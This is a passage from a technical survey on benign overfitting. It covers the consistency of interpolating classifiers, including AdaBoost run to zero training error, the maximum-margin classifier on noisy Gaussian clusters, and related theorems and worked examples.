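In the third row, the singularity comes from repeated composition. For inputs on the unit sphere, each layer transforms the correlation between two inputs by a fixed function. Near correlation 1, this function multiplies the gap to 1 by B, the mean of φ′(z)², which exceeds 1. Near correlation 0, it multiplies the correlation by S, the square of the mean of φ′(z), which is below 1. Two inputs with correlation 1 − s therefore stay close to correlation 1 for about ln(1/s)/ln B layers, during which their correlation is not multiplied by S. Their kernel value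 thus exceeds that of a distant pair by a factor of about s raised to the power −ln(1/S)/ln B. Since s is half the squared distance between the inputs, the kernel behaves like the distance to the power −a, with a = 2 ln(1/S)/ln B.

The kernel value of an input with itself becomes much larger than its kernel values with other inputs. The matrix inverse in the regression formula then has no effect on the sign of the prediction, so the classifier reduces to the Nadaraya–Watson vote. When a = d, the theorem of Devroye and colleagues applies, so the network classifier is weakly consistent for inputs with a density on the part of the sphere where all coordinates are nonnegative. For d = 2, the activation (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 has S = 1/2 and B = 2, which gives a = 2.

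Only the sign of this network's output is useful. In the second and third rows, the output at every new input tends to zero as the depth grows. If the output is used as a logistic score, the predicted probability therefore tends to one half everywhere, so even the consistent classifier in the third row is not logistically consistent. That classifier also inherits the logarithmic rate of the Hilbert kernel and needs an activation that matches the dimension of the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks of finite width and depth can be consistent.

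## Boosting run until the training error is zero

Nearest-neighbour rules fit every training label by construction. Boosting reaches zero training error by minimising a surrogate loss, originally the exponential loss and later the logistic loss. From the late 1990s, statisticians disagreed about whether to run it that long.

### One round at a time

Boosting builds a score f as a weighted sum of *base classifiers*, simple rules with values +1 and −1. The usual choice is a small decision tree, and the smallest is a *stump*, which compares one feature with a threshold. AdaBoost, the algorithm of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, adds one base classifier per round. Leo Breiman and others later recognised it as a greedy way to minimise the average *exponential loss*, exp(−y f(x)). Bickel, Ritov and Zakai (2006), in *Some Theory for Generalized Boosting Algorithms*, describe a round as follows:

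1. Give example i a weight proportional to exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)), so that badly fitted examples count most.
2. Find the base classifier h with the smallest weighted error e.
3. Add αh to the score, where α = ½ ln((1 − e)/e) is the coefficient that reduces the loss most.

Each round multiplies the average loss by 2√(e(1 − e)), which is less than 1 unless h does no better than guessing.

Take five inputs on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their clean labels are all +1, but noise has flipped the label at 3. The base classifiers are the two constant rules and the stumps with thresholds midway between neighbouring inputs.

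| Round | Rule added | Weighted error | Coefficient | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 everywhere | 1/5 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | +1 below 2.5, −1 above | 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1 below 3.5, +1 above | 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The first rule misclassifies only the example with the wrong label. The update then halves the weights of the other four examples and doubles the weight of this one, which then has half the total weight. After one or two rounds the classifier still predicts +1 everywhere, like the Bayes classifier. After the third round the scores are 0.44 at inputs 1 and 2, −0.66 at input 3, and 0.95 at inputs 4 and 5, so the classifier interpolates. It now predicts −1 on the whole interval from 2.5 to 3.5, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule would.

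LogitBoost, which Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 2000, applies the same idea to the logistic loss. It gives example i the weight 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ))). If each step minimises the loss exactly, the first round on the five points adds ln 4 instead of the ½ ln 4 added under exponential loss, because the score that minimises the exponential risk is half the log-odds, ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). The wrong label again gets four times the weight of each correct one. When an example has a large score of the wrong sign, its exponential weight can grow without limit, while its logistic weight never exceeds 1.

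### Stopping in time

Jiang (2004), in *Process Consistency for AdaBoost*, proved that AdaBoost is consistent if it stops after a suitable number of rounds, which depends on the sample size n. The proof compares AdaBoost on a sample with the same procedure run on the true distribution. Breiman had shown that the score from this idealised version converges to half the log-odds. For any fixed number of rounds, Jiang shows by induction over the rounds that the sample score approaches the idealised one as n grows, using a complexity bound based on the *VC dimension* of the base classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. If the number of rounds increases slowly enough with n, the sample score therefore converges to half the log-odds. The excess zero-one risk is at most the root-mean-square distance between the two, so it converges to zero.

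The theorem assumes that the inputs have a density and the log-odds function is continuous, which keeps η away from 0 and 1. It gives no usable stopping rule, and Jiang notes that the permitted number of rounds is unknown.

Tong Zhang and Bin Yu's *Boosting with early stopping* (2005) restricts the size of the steps and controls the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖f‖₁, instead of the number of rounds. Boosting must stop while this sum is below a bound β that grows slowly with n. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so over all scores with ‖f‖₁ ≤ β, the training and true logistic risks differ by at most about β√(V/n), where V is the VC dimension. This difference goes to zero if β grows more slowly than √n, and if no step exceeds h, β/h rounds keep the sum within β. The approximation step also requires that combinations of base classifiers can come close to every continuous function.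 The surrogate risk then converges to its minimum, so a rule stopped in this way is logistically consistent as well as consistent.

Bartlett and Traskin (2007), in *AdaBoost is Consistent*, removed the restriction on step sizes. They stop ordinary AdaBoost after n^(1−δ) rounds, where n is the number of training examples and δ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1, AdaBoost runs for about 4,000 rounds. They prove strong consistency, assuming only that the base classifiers have finite VC dimension and that combinations of them can approach the smallest exponential risk. Let A(f) be the exponential risk of f, Â(f) the average exponential loss of f on the training set, and A∗ the minimum of A(f).

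1. *Clipping.* Cut the score off at ±ζ, with ζ = κ ln n. No prediction changes sign, and the training loss rises by at most exp(−ζ) = n^(−κ).
2. *Complexity.* Over all clipped combinations of t base classifiers, Â and A differ by at most about ζ exp(ζ) √(V t ln t / n). With t = n^(1−δ) this is n^(κ−δ/2) times logarithmic factors, which tends to zero if κ < δ/2.
3. *Optimisation.* Compare AdaBoost with a reference score f̄, nearly the best among those with ‖f̄‖₁ ≤ κ ln n. After t rounds, AdaBoost's training loss exceeds Â(f̄) by at most a constant times 1/√(ln n).
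4. *Approximation.* Â(f̄) is close to A(f̄), which tends to A∗ because the limit on ‖f̄‖₁ keeps growing.
5. *Comparison.* The exponential risk of the clipped score therefore tends to A∗, and the excess zero-one risk is at most √(2(A − A∗)).

The third step is the slowest. Even with a negligible approximation error, the bound on the excess zero-one risk falls only like (ln n)^(−1/4), which is still 0.52 at a million examples. This step also fails for the logistic loss, because it needs the training loss to stay curved until it reaches its minimum. Along any base classifier, the second derivative of the average exponential loss equals the loss itself. For the logistic loss, Bartlett and Traskin could show only that the second derivative is at least the loss divided by n, which makes the resulting bound trivial. Matus Telgarsky proved consistency for the logistic loss in *Boosting with the Logistic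 Loss is Consistent* (2013).

### Boosting without end

The complexity bound becomes useless once the number of rounds is comparable to n. A sharper bound could extend the argument to somewhat more rounds, but not to an interpolating run with noisy labels. The training loss of such a run falls below A∗, so uniform convergence fails for the reason given earlier, and the second step in the chain of inequalities fails with it.

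The training error always reaches zero if the base classifiers can isolate each training input. Bickel and colleagues prove that AdaBoost fits every label within a constant times n² rounds. As long as any example is misclassified, some base classifier lowers the average loss by at least a constant divided by n². The loss starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the number of such rounds is limited.

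Bickel and colleagues, like Bartlett and Traskin, inferred that a classifier with zero training error cannot be consistent, apart from special cases. The Hilbert kernel rule shows that this does not follow. Whether unstopped boosting is inconsistent depends on the base classifiers, and inconsistency has been proven only for particular choices of them.

Jiang (2002) showed in *On weak base Hypotheses and their implications for boosting regression and classification* that for most common base classifiers, the advantage over random guessing stays above a positive constant on almost every sample. The training error therefore reaches zero, and Jiang warned that "boosting forever may not be good". According to Bickel and colleagues, Jiang also showed that boosted stumps centred on the observations converge to nearest-neighbour classification.

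The five-point example shows why. When thresholds lie midway between neighbouring inputs, every combination of stumps is constant on the interval around each input. Any combination that fits the labels is therefore the one-nearest-neighbour rule, whatever its coefficients, so its overfitting is tempered when the labels are noisy.

*Boosting with Noisy Data* (Jiang, 2004) gives further analytic examples of overfitting by unmodified AdaBoost. Lugosi and Vayatis (2004) state more broadly that unrestricted boosting is inconsistent "for most distributions", but add that the harm usually appears only after very many rounds.

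### Deep trees and isolated errors

In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2017) recommend boosting large trees for many rounds, rejecting the advice to stop early and use weak base classifiers. Their model for how boosting should work is the *random forest*, which grows deep trees, each on a random resample of the data, and takes a majority vote.

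Suppose the training inputs are spread so evenly over the d-dimensional unit cube that each has its own small cube of side 1/n, and that a fraction q of the labels are wrong. A deep tree can confine the effect of each wrong label to its small cube, so the total volume of error is qn · n^(−d), which tends to zero in two or more dimensions. Stumps cannot do this, because a sum of functions of single features can change sign only across long strips. David Mease and Abraham Wyner showed in 2008 that interpolating stumps disagree with the Bayes classifier on at least a fraction qᵈ(1 − 1/d)ᵈ of the inputs at every sample size. With q = 0.2 in two dimensions, this fraction is 0.01.

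This establishes that deep trees can represent a consistent interpolator, but not that AdaBoost finds one. Wyner and colleagues rely on simulations for that second claim. In the simplest simulation, all the clean labels are +1 and 20 per cent of the training labels are wrong, so every prediction of −1 disagrees with the Bayes classifier.

| Setting | One nearest neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
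|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, 400 examples | 21% | 13% after 100 rounds | 6% |
| 20 dimensions, 5,000 examples | about 20% | 0.08% after 1,000 rounds | 0.01% |

In twenty dimensions, AdaBoost's disagreement peaked at 14.3 per cent after nine rounds and had fallen to 1.75 per cent after 100, so most of the improvement came early.

Wyner and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A run of 1,000 rounds is the sum of ten blocks of 100, and each block alone fits all the training labels. The blocks make different mistakes near mislabeled training points, so many of the mistakes cancel in the sum. In a five-dimensional problem with 400 examples, the average correlation between blocks was 0.49, measured by which test points they got right. For comparable blocks of a random forest, it was 0.81.

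A constant η is a favourable test, however, because any smoothing moves the rule towards the right answer. The five-dimensional problem has a class boundary, with η equal to 0.2 on one side and 0.8 on the other. There the disagreement, averaged over 200 repetitions, fell from 19 per cent after ten rounds to 15 per cent after 100, which still leaves an excess risk of 0.09. A simulation at one sample size also cannot show that the excess risk tends to zero, and Wyner and colleagues do not prove that it does.

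Mease and Wyner also found cases where the probabilities implied by a long boosting run went to 0 or 1. In one simulation, the exponential loss on test data rose in every round while the test error fell. A low test error after long boosting therefore does not guarantee a low logistic risk.

### The largest ℓ1 margin

Gradient descent on a linear score approaches the maximum margin for a fixed Euclidean norm. AdaBoost changes one coefficient at a time. With small steps, it approaches the *maximum-ℓ1-margin classifier*, which has the largest minimum signed score among combinations with ‖f‖₁ = 1. In the five-point example, the margin after three rounds is 0.44/2.05 ≈ 0.21, below the maximum of 1/3, which is reached when the three rules have equal coefficients.

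Geoffrey Chinot and colleagues used this connection in *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (2021). Their clean labels are the signs of a linear function of p features, of which only about s matter, and m of the n training labels are wrong. An exponent α describes how rarely a linear combination of the features falls close to zero; it is 1 when these combinations have bounded densities. Let ν ≤ 1/6 be the learning rate, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be constants. After a number of rounds of order

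(n (s + m)^(α/2))^(2/(2+α)) · (log p)^κ₁ / ν²,

the prediction error relative to the clean rule is, with probability at least 1 − c/n, at most a constant times

((s + m)(log p)^κ₂ / n)^(α/(2+α)²).

For α = 1, the last exponent is 1/9, so halving the bound requires 512 times as many examples if s, m and p stay the same. In the worst case, the number of rounds is roughly proportional to n, which is slightly more than Bartlett and Traskin's theorem allows.

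The bound tends to zero only if (s + m)(log p)^κ₂ is negligible compared with n. The fraction of wrong labels must therefore vanish as the sample grows, so the theorem does not cover a constant flip rate, as in Jiang's setting. A larger margin also does not guarantee a lower error in practice. Wyner and colleagues recall that Breiman designed a variant of AdaBoost to maximise the smallest margin, and that it generalised worse than the original.

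### Stored and expressed label noise

These disagreements concern how far a wrong label influences predictions elsewhere. Nikolaou measures this influence separately from memorisation. *Storage* is the information a trained model contains about its training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. Applying an interpolating model to the training inputs recovers all the labels, so its storage is n times the conditional entropy of the label. In Nikolaou's experiment with 4,096 examples, this is about 2,437 bits for every interpolator, however well it predicts.

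*Expressed information* concerns a fresh input x. Imagine drawing a new training sample and retraining many times. Let π(x) be the probability that the prediction at x differs from its most frequent value, the *modal prediction*. The expressed information is the entropy of the prediction in bits,

V(x) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π).

Where the modal prediction agrees with the Bayes classifier, a retrained model disagrees with it with probability π(x). Elsewhere it disagrees with probability 1 − π(x). The expected excess risk is the average of these probabilities weighted by |2η − 1|. Since π is never more than V/2, this gives a bound on each side:

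E[ |2η − 1| π ] ≤ expected excess risk ≤ ½ E[ |2η − 1| V ] + E[ |2η − 1| · 1{modal prediction wrong} ].

The left side also depends only on V and η, because V determines π. So if η equals one half with probability zero, a learner is consistent if and only if its expressed information and the probability of a wrong modal prediction both tend to zero.

The label in this experiment depends on one feature with eight values, and the flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 mentioned earlier give a Bayes risk of 0.15.

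| Interpolating learner | Average V (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The modal prediction was wrong on at most 0.04 per cent of inputs for every interpolator, so almost all the excess risk came from unstable predictions. For gradient boosting, the average V and the average |2η − 1| of 0.7 put the two bounds at roughly 0.06 and 0.14, and the measured value is near the lower one. But with two classes, V only measures the instability π on another scale. The theorem shows what has to vanish, but we still have to analyse or run a learner to find out whether it does.

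In this experiment, boosting did better when stopped early. In a run that Nikolaou tracked round by round, the excess risk fell to 0.011 at round 15 and then rose to 0.050 at round 200, while V rose from 0.09 to 0.35 bits. With 20 per cent label noise added to four real datasets, the test error also rose after an early minimum, for example from 0.093 to 0.165 on a biopsy dataset. In the simulations of Wyner and colleagues, by contrast, longer boosting helped.

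Nikolaou's analysis of averaging suggests why the benefit is unreliable. A majority vote over models trained on independent samples reduces V exponentially in the number of models, wherever a single model's predictions are not evenly split. But the blocks of an AdaBoost run all use the same sample and fit the same wrong labels, so their errors near those labels need not cancel. A random forest has more protection because resampling leaves any given wrong label out of the training data for about 37 per cent of the trees. The remaining trees are enough to reproduce that label at its own input, but they are easier to outvote a short distance away.

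## The maximum-margin classifier on two noisy clusters

The theorem on AdaBoost's ℓ1 margin requires the fraction of wrong labels to vanish as the sample grows. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved a result for gradient descent on a linear score that allows a constant fraction. Under their assumptions, the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches, fits all the wrong labels and still has an error rate close to the best possible. However, the result requires the dimension to grow faster than the square of the sample size and the two classes to move apart.

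### The model and the theorem

In this section p is the dimension of the input and ε is the flip rate. A fair coin decides the clean label ỹ, and the input is

x = ỹμ + z,

where μ is a fixed vector and z is random noise with mean zero. The inputs therefore form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ. After a rotation, the coordinates of z are independent and *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The expected squared length of z is at least a constant times p. Finally, noise reverses the label with probability at most ε, which gives the recorded label y.

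Let δ be the failure probability that we are willing to accept, and let C be a large constant. The theorem assumes that

- n ≥ C ln(1/δ),
- p ≥ C n‖μ‖² and p ≥ C n² ln(n/δ),
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C ln(n/δ),
- ε ≤ 1/C.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training set is separable and the maximum-margin classifier w satisfies

P(Y ≠ sign(w·X)) ≤ ε + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p)

for some constant c > 0. The second term vanishes when ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than p, while the second condition keeps ‖μ‖² below p/n. Both are possible at once. For example, if p grows like n^2.5 and ‖μ‖² like n^1.4, the exponent grows like n^0.3.

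When the flips are random, ε is also the limit of the Bayes risk, so the classifier is consistent along such a sequence of distributions. Chatterji and Long also let an adversary choose which labels to flip. The bound still holds, but it no longer implies consistency, because if the adversary flips every label in one region, a classifier that predicts the flipped labels there can have risk below ε.

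The theorem comes close to a known limit. If only s of the p coordinates of μ are nonzero, all with the same fixed value, the bound is useful once s grows faster than √p. Chatterji and Long cite a 2009 result by Jin that learning is impossible in this model when n is fixed and s is at most of order √p, even without label noise. In their simulations with 100 examples, binary features and a flip rate of 0.1, the test error stayed flat as p grew to 3,000 with s = p^0.5, but approached 0.1 with s = p^0.55 and s = p^0.65.

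### The proof

The signed version of example i is uᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. A weight vector w classifies the example correctly if and only if w·uᵢ > 0. The signed examples with clean labels scatter around μ, and those with flipped labels scatter around −μ.

The proof first bounds the probability of error on a fresh input. The input's score multiplied by its clean label has mean w·μ and typical fluctuations of order ‖w‖. By Hoeffding's inequality, this product is negative with probability at most exp(−c(w·μ)²/‖w‖²), so showing that the signal-to-noise ratio w·μ/‖w‖ is large suffices.

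The maximum-margin classifier has no general formula, so Chatterji and Long follow gradient descent towards it. They use the exponential loss, which leads to the same direction as the logistic loss and makes the algebra easier. Starting from w = 0, each step adds

τ Σ ℓᵢuᵢ, with ℓᵢ = exp(−w·uᵢ),

where τ is the step size. So w is always a weighted sum of the signed examples, and the weight of each example is proportional to the loss it has accumulated during training. The danger is that flipped examples, which are harder to fit, keep much larger losses than the others and come to dominate the sum.

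High dimension prevents this. With high probability, every ‖uᵢ‖² lies between p/c₁ and c₁p for a constant c₁, and the inner product of any two different signed examples is at most c₁(‖μ‖² + √(p ln(n/δ))) in absolute value. These inner products are small relative to the squared lengths, so the examples are nearly orthogonal. Adding a positive multiple of one example to the weight vector therefore raises that example's score without much effect on the others.

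Chatterji and Long use this to prove by induction that, for any two examples with losses G and H, G never exceeds 4c₁²H. All losses start at 1.

- If G/H is at most 2c₁², one sufficiently small step cannot raise it above 4c₁².
- If G/H is above 2c₁², the example with the larger loss gets the larger weight in the next update, and its own score rises faster. This lowers ln(G/H) by at least τc₁pH. The cross terms can raise ln(G/H) by at most 8τc₁³nH(‖μ‖² + √(p ln(n/δ))). The two conditions on p make p much larger than n‖μ‖² and n√(p ln(n/δ)), so the ratio falls.

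Because the losses stay comparable, the flipped examples' share of the total loss is at most a constant times their share of the sample. Suppose ε is small enough to keep it below one eighth, and let R be the total loss at some step. The condition ‖μ‖² ≥ C ln(n/δ) ensures that μ·uᵢ is at least ½‖μ‖² for every clean example and at least −(3/2)‖μ‖² for every flipped one. The step therefore raises w·μ by at least

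τ‖μ‖²R (½ · 7/8 − 3/2 · 1/8) = ¼ τ‖μ‖²R.

(The published proof has a quarter in place of an eighth, which would make this lower bound zero. The slip is harmless because the theorem already allows ε to be as small as the argument needs.)

Each step also lengthens w by at most a constant times τ√p R. Summing over all steps gives a lower bound on w·μ and an upper bound on ‖w‖. Both contain the accumulated loss as a factor, which cancels in the ratio and leaves w·μ/‖w‖ ≥ c‖μ‖²/√p for some constant c. Substituting this into Hoeffding's bound proves the theorem.

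### A worked example

Suppose z has independent standard normal coordinates, n = 100, p = 100,000, ‖μ‖² = 200, and ten of the labels are wrong. If the signed examples were exactly orthogonal and equally long, all losses would fall at the same rate and w would be proportional to the sum u₁ + … + u₁₀₀. This sum is a useful approximation to the trained classifier. It equals 80μ plus a noise vector of length about √(100 × 100,000) ≈ 3,160.

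The score of a flipped training example under this sum has three parts:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The example itself, ‖uᵢ‖² | about 100,200 |
| The cluster centres in the other 99 examples (90 clean, 9 flipped) | −81 × 200 = −16,200 |
| Cross-noise from the other examples | random, standard deviation about 3,350 |

The total is about 84,000, or 25 standard deviations above zero, so the sum fits the wrong label. It gives clean examples a score of about 116,000.

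A fresh input contributes no term to the sum. Its score, multiplied by its clean label, has mean 80 × 200 = 16,000 and standard deviation ‖w‖ ≈ 3,360. The mean is about 4.8 standard deviations above zero, so the sign of the score disagrees with the clean label for about one input in a million. The zero-one risk is therefore within a millionth of 0.1. The sum fits the ten wrong training labels, but they have almost no effect on its predictions for fresh inputs.

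In this example, the maximum-margin classifier gives all training examples the same score. If we ignore the inner products between different noise vectors, equal scores require relative weights of about 0.87 for clean examples and 1.13 for flipped ones. The ratio falls to 4.5 and the disagreement rises to about four in a million.

The classifier w is far from the optimal direction μ, at an angle of about 72 degrees. It still predicts well because the noise in a new input is spread over 100,000 directions and has little effect along any one of them. Chatterji and Long compare this with a vote among 100 independent experts who are each right with probability 3/4. If we reverse 25 of the votes, the majority is still right more than 95 per cent of the time.

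The theorem does not establish the low error in this example. Its exponent is c × 0.4, so the exponential term would be 0.67 even with c = 1. The guarantee is weak because the bound on ‖w‖ adds the lengths of the examples as if they all pointed the same way. The sum is 100 × 316 = 31,600, which is ten times the true length of the noise and gives a ratio of 0.5.

### The logistic risk in the same example

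We can estimate the logistic risk of this classifier for the same numbers, although no cited theorem covers it. The clusters barely overlap, so η(x) is almost exactly 0.9 or 0.1 and the ideal score is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 or −2.20. The smallest possible logistic risk is 0.325.

The logistic risk diverges along the training path, as it did for the constant scores. Once scores on fresh data have a large typical size k, the risk is about 0.1k.

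Now keep the final direction but rescale it so that the average score, multiplied by the clean label, is ln 9. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.5, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.20/4.5 ≈ 0.49 around the ideal value. Near its minimum, the expected loss rises by ½η(1 − η) times the squared error in the score. The excess logistic risk is therefore about

½ × 0.09 × 0.49² ≈ 0.011.

The final direction thus contains nearly all the information needed for good probabilities, and only its length is wrong. The same calculation for a general flip rate ε gives an excess of about ½ε(1 − ε)(ln((1 − ε)/ε))² divided by the squared signal-to-noise ratio. In this Gaussian model, the rescaled classifier should therefore be logistically consistent whenever that ratio tends to infinity. Choosing the scale requires held-out examples or knowledge of the flip rate, because the training scores are all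 positive and do not reveal label noise.

The comparison inequality would bound the excess zero-one risk by 0.15 for an excess logistic risk of 0.011. The actual excess zero-one risk is about three in a million.

Gradient descent also passes close to the good scale. When the maximum-margin classifier gives each training example a score of 1, the average score on fresh examples is only 0.13 in size, so fresh scores reach 2.20 when training scores are near 16.5. With a step size of 1/300 on the average logistic loss, this takes roughly four million steps, although the classifier fits every label after the first step. The logistic risk therefore keeps falling long after interpolation begins. It later rises very slowly because scores grow only logarithmically, and it would be about 0.41 after a trillion steps. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*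 (2026) studies early stopping on such data.

### Recovering the lost factor of n

Later papers replace the step-by-step analysis of gradient descent with a closed-form formula for the maximum-margin classifier. Under their conditions, every training example is a support vector, so this classifier is also the shortest w that gives every signed example a score of exactly 1. The length of w can then be calculated accurately from the formula.

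Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, used this approach for clusters without flipped labels. When all noise coordinates have variance 1, their bound on the error is

exp(−C′n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p)).

If p is larger than n‖μ‖², the exponent is of order n‖μ‖⁴/p, which is n times the exponent in Chatterji and Long's bound. In the worked example, this fraction is 33 instead of 0.4. For Gaussian clusters, Cao and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same form when one term in the denominator dominates, so the exponent is then correct up to a constant.

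The theorem also covers noise whose variances λ₁, λ₂, … differ between directions. The sum of the λₖ has to be large so that the training examples are nearly orthogonal, but the noise the classifier picks up from training depends on the sum of the λₖ². If λₖ = k^(−a) with a between ½ and 1, the first sum diverges as the dimension p grows and the second converges. The cluster separation required for a given error then does not depend on p. With equal variances and a fixed n, ‖μ‖ has to grow faster than p^(1/4).

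Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, obtained the stronger exponent for flipped labels and Gaussian noise of equal variance. Their bound is essentially ε + exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/p) when ‖μ‖ and p/n are large. It requires p to exceed constant multiples of n ln n and n‖μ‖², plus a smaller term, in place of the n² ln n in the earlier theorem. However, their guarantee can fail with probability of order 1/n, while Chatterji and Long's allows a failure probability exponentially small in n.

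The example also illustrates the claim that classical margin bounds cannot explain such results. One standard bound has the leading term 4r‖w‖/√n, where r is the largest input length and w is scaled to give a minimum training score of 1. Here r is about 316 and ‖w‖ is about 0.030, so the term is about 3.8. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no information.

Interpolation does make the classifier slightly less accurate. Wang and Thrampoulidis compared the interpolating solution with *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖² to the squared loss. Without label flips and with roughly equal variances, their error bound improves steadily as the penalty grows. In the limit of an infinite penalty, the classifier is the plain sum of signed examples. In the example, the sum likewise has the higher ratio, 4.8 compared with 4.5 for the maximum-margin classifier. They also found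 that setting the penalty to zero is best in a case where one noise direction has a much larger variance than the others.

### Strong signals and heavy tails

The results with flipped labels so far require ‖μ‖² to be at most of order p/n. A stronger signal may not always help when some labels are wrong. As the clusters move apart, a flipped example lies deeper inside the wrong cluster, and the classifier must distort its direction more to fit that example.

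Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, analysed this case. Their result is easiest to see when the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal to one another and to μ, and all have squared length p. Solving for equal training scores then gives

(‖w‖/(w·μ))² = [ p/(n‖μ‖⁴) + (1 + 4ε(1 − ε))/‖μ‖² + 4ε(1 − ε)n/p ] / (1 − 2ε)².

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the same three terms are correct up to constant factors when the vectors are only nearly orthogonal. The third term does not contain μ and is zero when there are no flips. With wrong labels, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore has a ceiling that no amount of separation can raise. For n = 100 and p = 100,000, the formula gives:

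| ‖μ‖² | Ratio without flips | Ratio with ε = 0.1 | Zero-one risk with ε = 0.1, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.107 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 15 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 315 | 41 | 0.100 |

The behaviour changes around ‖μ‖² = p/n, which is 1,000 here. Below this, the flips reduce the ratio by a modest factor. Far above it, the ten flipped examples have the same total weight in w as the ninety clean ones, so the μ components of the two groups nearly cancel and w becomes almost perpendicular to μ. It still classifies well because the small remaining component multiplies a very large signal.

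In the same idealised case, the relative weight of a clean example falls towards 2ε as the signal grows. If the inner products between noise vectors change this weight by more than 2ε, it can become negative, in which case the closed form fails. This is why the conditions of Hashimoto and colleagues are stricter for small positive flip rates. Unlike the two earlier theorems with label noise, their result allows any flip rate between 0 and ½.

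For Gaussian noise, ratios of 15 and 41 both give a negligible error. The difference matters when the noise has heavier tails. If we know only the variance of the noise, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the excess risk by about half the inverse square of the ratio. In the worked example the bound is 0.02, compared with a few millionths under Gaussian noise.

Hashimoto and colleagues require only slightly more than two finite moments for the noise coordinates, and they allow the noise vectors to have very different lengths. An example with a long noise vector does not dominate the classifier, because a small weight is enough to fit it. Heavier tails require more dimensions to make the examples nearly orthogonal. A dimension p of order n² is sufficient for Gaussian noise, while order n³ is sufficient for noise with bounded fourth moments and vectors of similar length. The paper's simulations suggest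 that overfitting stops being benign when the noise has fewer than two finite moments, but the paper does not prove this.

*Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs* (Okudo and Kobayashi, 2024) had earlier extended the original proof to noise whose tails fall like exp(−t^α), with α between 0 and 2. The exponent in the error bound becomes (‖μ‖⁴/p)^(α/2), so convergence is slower when the tails are heavier, but ‖μ‖ still only has to grow faster than p^(1/4) when n is fixed. The motivation for the extension was that many features from convolutional networks trained on image datasets had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

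Okudo and Kobayashi also derive an upper limit on the step size, which shrinks as the tails get heavier. The limit is a sufficient condition in their proof, so exceeding it does not necessarily make overfitting harmful. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on the training set, and the 2023 result on constant step sizes shows that gradient descent still reaches it with large steps.

All these theorems concern scores of the form w·x, with no constant term. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds one. The constant makes all inputs slightly more similar, which tightens the conditions for benign overfitting, especially when labels are noisy. But if the noise in the inputs has equal variance in every direction, the threshold does not change.

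### Does the separation of the clusters make the problem easy?

The theorem of Chatterji and Long requires ‖μ‖² to grow at least like ln n, so the clusters move apart as the sample grows and the Bayes risk tends to the flip rate ε. In the limit, η(x) is 1 − ε or ε at almost every input. One could object that the classifier can then reach the flip rate just by recognising which cluster an input belongs to, without learning a boundary along which the labels are ambiguous.

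Even when the clusters are well separated, an interpolating classifier's risk can exceed the label-flip rate ε. With ε = 0.1, the one-nearest-neighbour rule would have a zero-one risk of 0.18 even if the nearest training point always came from the correct cluster. The maximum-margin classifier does better because it combines all 100 training labels to classify each new input.

Separation is also not enough to make the maximum-margin classifier consistent. For Gaussian noise and p much larger than n², Hashimoto and colleagues prove that its risk tends to ε if ‖μ‖ grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4), but not if ‖μ‖ grows at that rate or more slowly. In the first row of the table above, where ‖μ‖ equals (p/n)^(1/4), the best rule disagrees with the clean label about once in a hundred million inputs, but the maximum-margin classifier has a zero-one risk of 0.27.

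These theorems require separation, however, which limits what they establish about collecting more data. Suppose n grows from 100, its value in the worked example, while ‖μ‖² stays at 200 and p = 10n². At n = 10,000 the ratio is down to 0.5 and the zero-one risk is about 0.35, and as n grows further the risk tends to one half. Overfitting is then catastrophic, even though the Bayes risk stays at 0.1. If p stays fixed as well, the distribution does not change with n, and no linear classifier interpolates a large enough Gaussian sample with flipped labels.

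## Spiked covariance, where signs are right though the regression fit is poor

The cluster theorems require the two classes to move apart. Interpolation can also be benign when the inputs form a single cloud with the class boundary through its centre, provided the cloud has a few directions of large variance and very many of small variance. The analysis comes from linear regression, where the interpolating solution of smallest norm has a closed form. In high dimensions this solution is often also the maximum-margin classifier, and it can predict the right sign almost everywhere even when its predicted values are nearly useless.

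In this section d is the input dimension, ν is the flip rate, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions.

### How linear regression absorbs noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied responses of the form y = x·θ∗ + noise, where the noise has variance σ². With more dimensions than examples, many vectors θ fit the training data exactly. The *minimum-norm interpolator* is the shortest of them,

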